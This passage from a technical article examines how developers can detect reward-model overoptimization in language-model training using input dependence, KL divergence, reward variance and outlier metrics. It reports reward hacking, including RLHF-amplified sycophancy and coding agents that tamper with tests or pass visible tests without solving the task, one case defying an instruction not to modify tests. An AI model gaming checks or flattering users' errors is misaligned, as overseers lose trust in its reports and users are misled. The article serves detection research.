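The order of events could also be different when a policy exploits a reward model. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline in input dependence mainly to rewards that give the policy too little to learn from. By contrast, a policy that exploits a reward model often has a clear incentive to do the wrong thing. In the invented stock-phrase example, input dependence began to fall about 15 steps after accuracy did, so an alarm based on it would have come too late.

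### What the usual signals detect

KL divergence is more closely connected to overoptimization than the other signals developers already log. A developer who knew the constants in Gao and colleagues' formula could calculate the KL divergence at which to stop. But the constants depend on the reward model, and fitting them requires gold scores, which developers don't have.

In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label the training data for smaller proxies and then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. As the KL divergence grew, the gold score fell late in training with an ordinary proxy but continued to rise with the team's own reward model, InfoRM. A limit on KL divergence that stopped the ordinary proxy's run in time could have stopped the InfoRM run while it was still improving.

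KL divergence has one advantage as an alarm, which is that it must show some rise when a policy loses much of its input dependence. This follows from Wang and colleagues' proof that if a policy stays close enough to the reference model on every prompt, its input dependence must also stay close to the reference model's. They warn that the guarantee is too loose to give useful numbers, and the rise may be as hard to see as it was in Ye and colleagues' majority-vote run.

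Answer length can change in either direction. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that a Llama 2 policy trained with an ordinary reward model wrote much longer answers than one trained with InfoRM. But responses shrank in the run that ended in "Thought Process:". Wang and colleagues found that reasoning got shorter in all eight training runs where they examined its length. One of these was a Sokoban run that used their remedy, which helps preserve input dependence, so shorter reasoning alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong.

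Entropy is just as ambiguous. It stayed high or rose in the agents' runs but fell in the run that ended in three dots, and it can also fall because a model has improved. To use it as a warning, a developer would need to know in advance which kind of failure to expect.

Checking whether outputs follow the required format is even less useful, because a model can put a generic plan between the right tags as easily as a specific one. Some of Wang and colleagues' runs had near-perfect formatting but low input dependence.

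Reward variance, which measures how much rewards differ across several attempts at the same prompt, is a more serious alternative to input dependence. It takes almost no extra computation, and its correlation with reward was 0.63, compared with 0.39 between input dependence and success. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, and part of the stronger correlation follows from how variance is calculated. If every attempt either passes or fails and the pass rate is p, the variance is p(1 − p). This rises from 0.09 at a pass rate of 10 per cent to 0.25 at 50 per cent, so on hard tasks more success automatically means more variance.

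The variance falls again as the pass rate rises above 50 per cent. A policy that improves from a pass rate of 50 per cent to 98 per cent on every prompt ends with a variance of 0.02, 8 per cent of its starting level. The team's rule could count this as a collapse, although stopping training at that point would do little harm. Majority voting has the same ambiguity, because the variance is zero whenever all eight responses agree, whether on the correct answer or on "1".

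### Looking for unusual answers

In both of their papers, Miao and colleagues look for answers whose representations inside the reward model are unlike those of anything the reference model writes. They don't measure whether answers depend on their prompts.

Their reward model, InfoRM, first turns the prompt and answer into a short vector, typically 128 or 256 numbers, and then calculates the reward from that vector alone. Training favours vectors that predict people's preferences and penalizes them for retaining other information about the text. This is meant to remove features such as length when they have nothing to do with quality. (InfoRM is the same reward model that produced the weak mathematics policy in the comparison by Yang, Yang and colleagues, so it doesn't always succeed.)

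To identify answers that exploited the reward, the team asked GPT-4 to flag any that were repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. Most of the flagged answers had vectors far from those of the reference model's answers, while the trained policy's other answers had vectors close to them.

The 2024 paper turns this observation into a score called the Cluster Separation Index, or CSI. Miao and colleagues calculate it in three steps:

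1. Group the trained policy's answers into clusters of similar vectors.
2. Find the centre of each cluster and measure its distance d to the nearest answer from the reference model.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of answers in the cluster, n, and add up the results.

CSI = Σ n·d, where n is the number of answers in a cluster and d is the cluster's distance. Suppose a policy writes 500 answers, with 480 in a cluster at a distance of 0.2 and 20 in another at a distance of 5. The CSI is 480 × 0.2 + 20 × 5 = 196. If the distant cluster grows to 200 of the 500 answers, the CSI rises to 300 × 0.2 + 200 × 5 = 1,060.

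When the team trained a policy with an ordinary reward model on requests for help, the CSI jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. With InfoRM, the CSI stayed much lower. The jump coincided with the appearance of the unusual answers, which shows that the score detects what it was designed to detect, but not that it rose before quality began to fall. The team describes the detection as timely but lists "some latency" among the method's limitations, along with the need to generate answers to a set of test prompts.

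The 2025 paper replaces the CSI with a statistical test. For an answer with vector s, Miao and colleagues calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

where μ is the average vector of the reference model's answers and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much the vectors vary in each direction. Ordinary distance treats all directions alike, but this one counts a deviation as larger where the reference model's answers hardly vary.

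For example, suppose the vectors have only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. An answer 3 above average on the first number has a D² of 1, while an answer 3 above average on the second has a D² of 36. If the reference model's vectors follow a normal distribution, 1 per cent of them should have a D² above 9.2, so the test flags the second answer but not the first. The share of answers flagged is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, or MOP. If training changes nothing, the MOP should be about 1 per cent.

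The team tested the MOP on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When they trained with an ordinary reward model, the MOP started low and then rose sharply. In the same experiments, GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with the reference model's at different stages of training, and the policies' win rate fell markedly in the later stages. The team does not report a lead time between the rise in the MOP and the decline in quality.

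They also used the MOP to decide when to stop training. The resulting policy had a higher win rate than either a policy trained to the end with the same ordinary reward model or one trained with a KL penalty. This supports using the MOP as an alarm, because acting on it led to a better policy. But the team doesn't state how high the MOP had to rise before they stopped, or describe a comparison with stopping at a fixed step. If quality always falls late in training, stopping early may help even without the MOP.

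The MOP was also a sensible guide to settings. When the team varied how strongly InfoRM compresses its vectors, the MOP rose late in training at all strengths below 0.1 and stayed low at 0.1 and above. The win rate was highest at 0.1. The MOP's low value was less informative when the team added a penalty on Mahalanobis distance to the reward, because training then directly reduced the quantity being measured. The win rates are better evidence in that case.

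The MOP worked only with InfoRM's vectors. In an ordinary reward model's internal representation, the unusual answers were often harmless. Developers who want to use the MOP with another reward model therefore have to train InfoRM as well and run every test answer through it. Even with InfoRM, neither Euclidean nor cosine distance clearly separated the flagged answers.

Some of the team's published examples of reward hacking contain text that would fit almost any prompt. One answer about unusual Christmas traditions ends with a long string of good wishes, including "Have fun and stay curious." Another, about soil for cacti, includes a wish for happy and healthy plants and then continues with advice about moving succulents outdoors. Two others are general refusals. The MOP may therefore detect some prompt-independent text, but it doesn't compare answers across prompts. It could rise just as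 much if the policy's answers went wrong in a different way for each topic.

The 2024 paper by Miao and colleagues came closest to comparing a warning sign with true quality, because it included experiments with a gold model. But those experiments didn't measure input dependence, and the paper demonstrated the CSI on policies trained with real human preferences, for which no gold score exists. Wang and colleagues measured input dependence, but without a learned reward. None of these papers tracks input dependence and a gold score through the same run, so they don't show which falls first when a policy exploits a reward model.

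## When does the sign mislead?

Answers to different prompts can become alike even though the policy hasn't exploited its reward. These false alarms come from rewards that give the policy too little to learn from, supervised training on narrow examples, and developers who wanted the answers to be alike. A policy can also exploit a bad reward without showing this sign, by giving answers that closely fit their prompts.

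### Rewards that teach too little

If every attempt at a puzzle earns about the same reward, a policy can learn almost nothing from comparing them, but training keeps changing its parameters. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why their agents' reasoning stopped depending on the task.

For a prompt x, let A be an attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for that prompt. Let s be the gradient of the attempt's log-probability, the direction in which the parameters would move to make that attempt more probable. The part of the update that comes from the reward is the average of A·s. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average can't be larger than the root mean square of A times that of s. The mean square of A is the reward variance, so

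‖average of A·s‖ ≤ √Var(R | x) · √(average of ‖s‖²)

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for solving a puzzle and nothing for failing. If it solves the puzzle in half its attempts, the first factor is 0.5. If it solves the puzzle once in a hundred attempts, the factor is 0.1, so the ceiling on what the reward can contribute is a fifth as high. If it never succeeds, the ceiling is zero.

Training objectives often include terms that don't depend on the reward, such as the KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which encourages varied outputs. Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six equal groups by reward variance. The reward's part of the gradient was larger in groups with higher variance, while the part from the KL and entropy terms was about the same size in all six. These terms therefore make up more of the update on low-variance prompts. The argument is that they gradually erase the differences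 between prompts because they apply in the same way to every prompt.

The bound needs a qualification for GRPO, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards and so cancels the first factor. Lower reward variance instead makes the estimated update noisier. For a given amount of randomness in the rewards, halving the reward variance doubles the minimum error in the update.

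The weakest step of the argument is the last one, which claims that KL and entropy regularization erase input dependence. A KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model's outputs for the same prompt, and those outputs normally depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues prove that a policy close enough to the reference model keeps a similar input dependence. In their experiments, runs with KL or entropy regularization as an intervention kept their input dependence steady, while the plain run lost it. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim. Random drift from noisy updates may better explain the loss, since all prompts share the same parameters.

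More direct evidence that low reward variance itself does harm comes from an experiment on Sokoban. At every step, the team ranked the prompts by reward variance, split them into quarters, and trained each of four copies of an agent on a different quarter.

| Prompts used | Reward variance | Success (%) | Input-dependence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1 | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5 | 0.93 |
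| Third quarter | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7 | 0.81 |
| Lowest quarter | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0 | 0.73 |

The input-dependence score falls steadily from the top row to the bottom. Wang and colleagues say success does too, but it is slightly higher in the lowest quarter than in the third. That difference means little, because a single test on 512 puzzles has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points at this success rate. The meaningful gap is between the top two quarters and the bottom two, which is also where the reward variance drops. The agent probably failed the low-variance puzzles almost every time, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a weak signal from the effect of puzzles that were too hard.

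Another of their results fits the explanation less well. A run trained on only the lower-variance half of the prompts reached a success rate of 29 per cent, against 17 per cent for a run that used all of them. If low-variance prompts mainly add noise, removing the higher-variance half should have lowered the success rate. Training on only the higher-variance half did work better still, at 44 per cent.

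### Filtering prompts, and why it can backfire

To remedy this, the team ranks the prompts in each batch by reward variance and trains only on the top ones, keeping just enough to account for 90 per cent of the batch's total variance. Suppose three of eight prompts have variances of 6, 5 and 4, and the other five have 0.1 each. The top three account for 15 of the total 15.5, so the filter discards the other five.

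The team tested 40 combinations of task, model and algorithm. Peak success was higher with the filter in 30, lower in 8 and the same in 2. For the main model, filtering added 16 percentage points on Sokoban.

Filtering works badly when all the prompts have similar variance, because it throws away useful data. In one FrozenLake experiment with GRPO, the standard deviation of the prompts' variances was 0.33 times their mean, and filtering lowered success by 5 points. In two Sokoban settings where filtering helped, the ratio was above 1. Wang and colleagues suggest checking this ratio before training, which takes little work, but three settings are too few to establish a threshold.

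Luck can also create reward variance. When more of the agent's moves on FrozenLake were made random, its reasoning depended less on its input. The filter still helped when up to half of the moves were random, but not at 80 per cent or above. High reward variance therefore doesn't always mean that some attempts were better than others.

So the same loss of input dependence can result from too little useful reward or from too much optimization of a flawed reward, and a remedy for one cause may be wrong for the other. Suppose a policy has begun to add a stock phrase that earns too much reward to some of its answers. Prompts on which it uses the phrase only sometimes will have high reward variance, so the filter would select them and could spread the phrase faster. But stopping early is a poor response to a weak signal, because the agent hasn't yet learned the task. It needs prompts it can solve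 some of the time, or rewards that distinguish better attempts from worse ones. Nobody seems to have tested the filter on a reward known to be exploitable, although Wang and colleagues warn that a capable model could exploit the filter by making its own rewards more variable.

### Repetition learned from examples

OpenAI's text-davinci-002, the model studied in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, looked like a clear case of damage from reinforcement learning. Asked "Are bugs real?", it nearly always replied that there was no one answer to the question, and it gave almost the same reply to "Are AIs real?" When Janus edited part of an answer to claim that bugs were only shadows, the model's continuation took up the claim but still ended with exactly the same sentence. Asked for a random whole number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas the original model's choices were fairly even. Raising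 the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon became nonsense.

Janus mistakenly believed that human-feedback training was the cause. Other people shared this belief, and nobody challenged it for months. OpenAI later said it had trained the model with supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had given 7 out of 7. No reward model scored the model's answers during training.

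The correction doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as an indirect cause. The highly rated outputs came from a mix of earlier trained models. If reinforcement learning had given any of those models stock answers, text-davinci-002 could have learned them from the outputs, much as recycled text may have helped to spread OpenAI's goblins. Choosing only top-rated outputs also mildly optimizes for ratings. But text-davinci-002's outputs alone couldn't show which training method had produced them.

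*InstructReplay* (2026) found similar effects with known training data. It fine-tuned three instruction-following models on short factual questions and answers. When later asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, one of the models, SmolLM3, wrote a single sentence that wasn't in lowercase. Across 60 fine-tuned checkpoints, those whose answers had shrunk more also tended to have lost more accuracy on an instruction-following test (rank correlation 0.77). The models had learned the form of the training answers and used it where the prompt asked for something else.

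Topics can recur for the same reason. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), a fine-tuned model told stories about a girl in a village more often than the model it started from, and cut off about a third of its stories. Its jokes became more varied, but it consistently stopped before the punchline, so the greater variety didn't indicate a better model either. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the common explanation that a model trained on a small, curated dataset overfits the dominant patterns and neglects rarer ones.

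Supervised training can also make a model less responsive to instructions. Dierking and colleagues found that their models became harder to steer towards the opposing side after supervised fine-tuning, as well as after DPO and reinforcement learning. During supervised fine-tuning, the models came to choose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data.

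### Sameness that developers want

Some prompts should get the same answer. Suppose four of eight test prompts are dangerous requests and four are harmless questions. If a policy answers each harmless question properly and responds to every dangerous request with "I can't help with that", its input dependence is 2 bits, compared with 3 bits if all eight answers were different. Cross-scoring would match only about five of the eight answers to their own prompts, because the four refusals are identical.

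Suppose another policy refuses the four harmless questions and helps with the four dangerous requests. Its input dependence and retrieval accuracy are exactly the same, because they measure how much the answers vary with the prompt, not whether they vary in the right way.

Models differ in how repetitive their refusals are. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. When GPT-4o refused, it gave no reason 92 per cent of the time. Two Llama 3.1 models also usually gave no reason, and all three often used something close to a template. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, gave an ethical reason in 92 per cent of its refusals.

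The wording of refusals also changes over time. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90 per cent of their refusals, but by early 2026 this had fallen to between 0 and 4 per cent. Someone who counted refusals by searching for "I'm sorry" could have mistaken this change for a drop in refusals.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) distinguishes the short, formulaic statement that the model won't comply from the explanation that follows. It also distinguishes explanations that name the request from ones that refer only to "such a request". A developer could accept a fixed opening statement and measure only how much the explanation depends on the prompt.

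A required output format can make a correct policy look almost as bad as a broken one. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained models to decide whether a passage answered a search query, answering only "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". Even a perfect model's answer carries at most 1 bit of information about the query and passage. With eight query-passage pairs, half of them relevant, cross-scoring would on average match only two of the eight answers to the right pair, compared with one by chance.

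Choi's main experiment also shows a kind of input dependence that developers usually want to reduce. Models often perform better or worse when someone rewords an instruction without changing its meaning. Choi measured this as the standard deviation of a model's performance across several paraphrases. The standard deviation fell by about 54 to 71 per cent after training with a single fixed instruction in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but it didn't reliably change in the 8-billion-parameter model.

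If a prompt consists of a meaning M and a wording W, its input dependence splits into two parts:

I(M,W;Y) = I(M;Y) + I(W;Y|M)

An answer can carry information about the prompt's meaning and, once the meaning is known, about its wording. Training that makes a model more robust should reduce the information about wording and preserve the information about meaning. A single score for the total can't distinguish this from a loss of information about meaning, but tests with both paraphrases and changes of meaning can.

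To tell wanted sameness from unwanted sameness, a developer has to compare the outputs with the intended behaviour. The ratio of matching answers that Skobelev and colleagues used does this for one prompt at a time. A developer could extend it to answers to different prompts, using a set of approved answers as the target. In the refusal example, 6 of the 28 possible pairs of prompts should receive matching answers. A policy that refuses six of the eight prompts has 15 matching pairs, so its ratio is 15/6, or 2.5. A policy that refuses exactly the wrong four prompts still has a ratio of 1, so the developer also has to check which prompts the matching answers belong to.

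For a marker, this means deciding how often it should appear for each kind of prompt. Suppose a company wants only its medical answers to end with a reminder to see a doctor, and wants all of them to do so. The reminder is working well if it appears in 98 per cent of medical answers, but it is a fault if it also appears in 30 per cent of answers about spreadsheets. An average over all prompts would not show this difference.

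A model's house style should also change when a user asks for something else. The default and steering tests that Dierking and colleagues used for values would work for style too. If a model normally uses bullet points but writes in paragraphs on request, the bullet points are a default. If it still uses them when the user asks for a poem, training has probably damaged its ability to follow the prompt.

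### Exploitation that follows the prompt

Agreeing with the user is a good way for a model to earn undeserved reward, and it makes the model's answers depend closely on the prompt. Suppose that half of a group of users say they think the capital of Peru is Lima, and the other half say Cusco. An honest model answers Lima every time, so its answers carry no information about what each user believes. A model that always agrees repeats each user's answer, so its answers carry 1 bit of information about the user's belief. The second model therefore has higher input dependence than the first, but its accuracy is 50 per cent instead of 100.

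Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured how often reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a hint that the user believed a wrong answer, such as a hesitant suggestion. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts.

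They then used best-of-n sampling to test whether this difference would affect the chosen answers under stronger optimization. Taking more samples made the chosen answer more likely to agree with the user's mistake on prompts where the reward models had favoured agreement, and less likely on the other prompts. So the same optimization pressure can improve some answers and worsen others, depending on what the reward favours under each prompt.

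How much the policy changes also depends on how often it initially agreed. Suppose that agreeing answers always earn 1 point more than corrections and that β is 0.5. Under the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty, a model that initially agreed 20 per cent of the time ends up agreeing 65 per cent of the time, while one that started at 0.1 per cent reaches only 0.7 per cent. A model that is confident of the facts is therefore harder to train into agreeing with errors.

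The reward here favours whatever the user believes, so it can favour opposite claims under different prompts. In Mao and colleagues' terms, this preference belongs to the prompt-related part of the reward, so removing the prompt-free part would leave it in place. A correction that favours answers that reveal the prompt could make the problem worse, because an answer that agrees with the user repeats the user's claim. The direct test is to ask the same factual question with opposite beliefs attached and check that the answer stays the same. Shapira and colleagues didn't measure input dependence, so its rise is a prediction, but it follows almost by definition if answers start to track users' beliefs.

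Programming agents can exploit rewards just as specifically. They often earn their reward by passing tests, and an agent may alter the tests or write a program that works only on the cases they cover. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) classifies such behaviour in agents that repair software. Its category of test-oracle tampering covers changes to whatever decides if the program is correct, such as the tests or their expected outputs. In a mild case involving the web framework Django, the agent noted an instruction not to modify the tests in any way, then added a new file to the project's test folder.

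*SpecBench* (2026) measures the wider problem of passing tests without doing the job. It gives agents 30 large programming tasks, from parsers to operating-system kernels, each with one set of tests visible to the agent and one hidden. An agent that passes 98 per cent of the visible tests but 60 per cent of the hidden ones has a gap of 38 points. The agents did about equally well on the visible tests, but the gap grew with the complexity of the task and was larger for weaker models. A gap can also come from ordinary bugs that the visible tests miss, so it measures exploitation only indirectly and isn't a count of tampering.

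Code written only to pass the visible tests can depend heavily on its prompt. For example, a program that should convert any date to another format might only store the right outputs for the three dates in those tests. Cross-scoring would easily match this program to its task because it contains those dates and perhaps the name of the test file. A proper solution might contain none of these details and be harder to match.

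Some tampering is more generic. An agent might learn one line of code that skips every test in any project, and counting repeated lines across unrelated tasks should reveal it. Hidden tests would catch both kinds of tampering, as long as the agent can't access them.

### Telling the causes apart

When answers to different prompts become alike, a few more measurements should narrow down the cause. The procedure below is an inference from the studies so far. Researchers have used most of its parts separately, but no one appears to have tested whether together they identify the cause correctly.

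Before looking for a fault, the developer should compare the repeated text with the intended behaviour for each kind of prompt. Repetition that matches the intended behaviour does not indicate a fault.

The developer can next compare checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, much as Karouzos and colleagues compared the stages of Olmo 3. If the repeated text was already as common before reinforcement learning, the current reward didn't introduce it, and the developer should look for the source in the supervised training data. Those data may contain answers from an older model that learned to produce the text under its own reward, so the developer should also check where the examples came from.

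If the text appeared during reinforcement learning, the developer can score it under swapped prompts. For a complete stock answer, the developer should pair it with a hundred unrelated prompts and compare its score with those of the policy's other answers to each prompt. For a phrase such as "Stay curious!", it's better to score the same answers with and without the phrase. If the text scores higher under nearly every prompt, it is rewarded regardless of the request.

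This test has to use the same reward function as training. Under a majority vote, a single "1" has no score of its own, so the developer would need to submit eight copies together. OpenAI's goblins spread to prompts where the Nerdy reward didn't apply, so scoring the goblin outputs only on those prompts would have missed the cause. The developer therefore has to test every reward in the training mix, under the instructions that go with it.

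Reward variance can help identify a weak signal if it is tracked from the start of the run. If the signal is too weak, most prompts should have low variance before the answers become alike. In a run that exploits its reward, variance may be adequate at first and fall only once every answer uses the same trick. Variance can end near zero in both cases, so its final value can't distinguish them. The table gives the pattern each cause should produce.

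| Cause | Repeated text before reinforcement learning | Its reward under swapped prompts | Reward variance before the change | Training reward during the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed reward | Rare | Higher than that of other answers | Often substantial | Rises |
| Weak signal | Rare | No higher | Low on most prompts | Flat or falling |
| Supervised training | Already common | Could be either | Could be either | No clear pattern |

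Real runs won't always match a single row. A policy might pick up a phrase from its examples and then use it more because it raises the reward, or a habit might spread alongside good answers without affecting the reward. The best way to confirm a diagnosis is to return to a checkpoint from just before the change and train two copies that differ only in the suspected cause. Ye and colleagues ran a similar test when they excluded the final answer from the policy update. If the suspected cause is a weak signal, one copy could train on prompts with higher reward variance. If it is a flaw in the reward, one copy could train with a corrected reward, though someone would still have to judge whether its answers were better.
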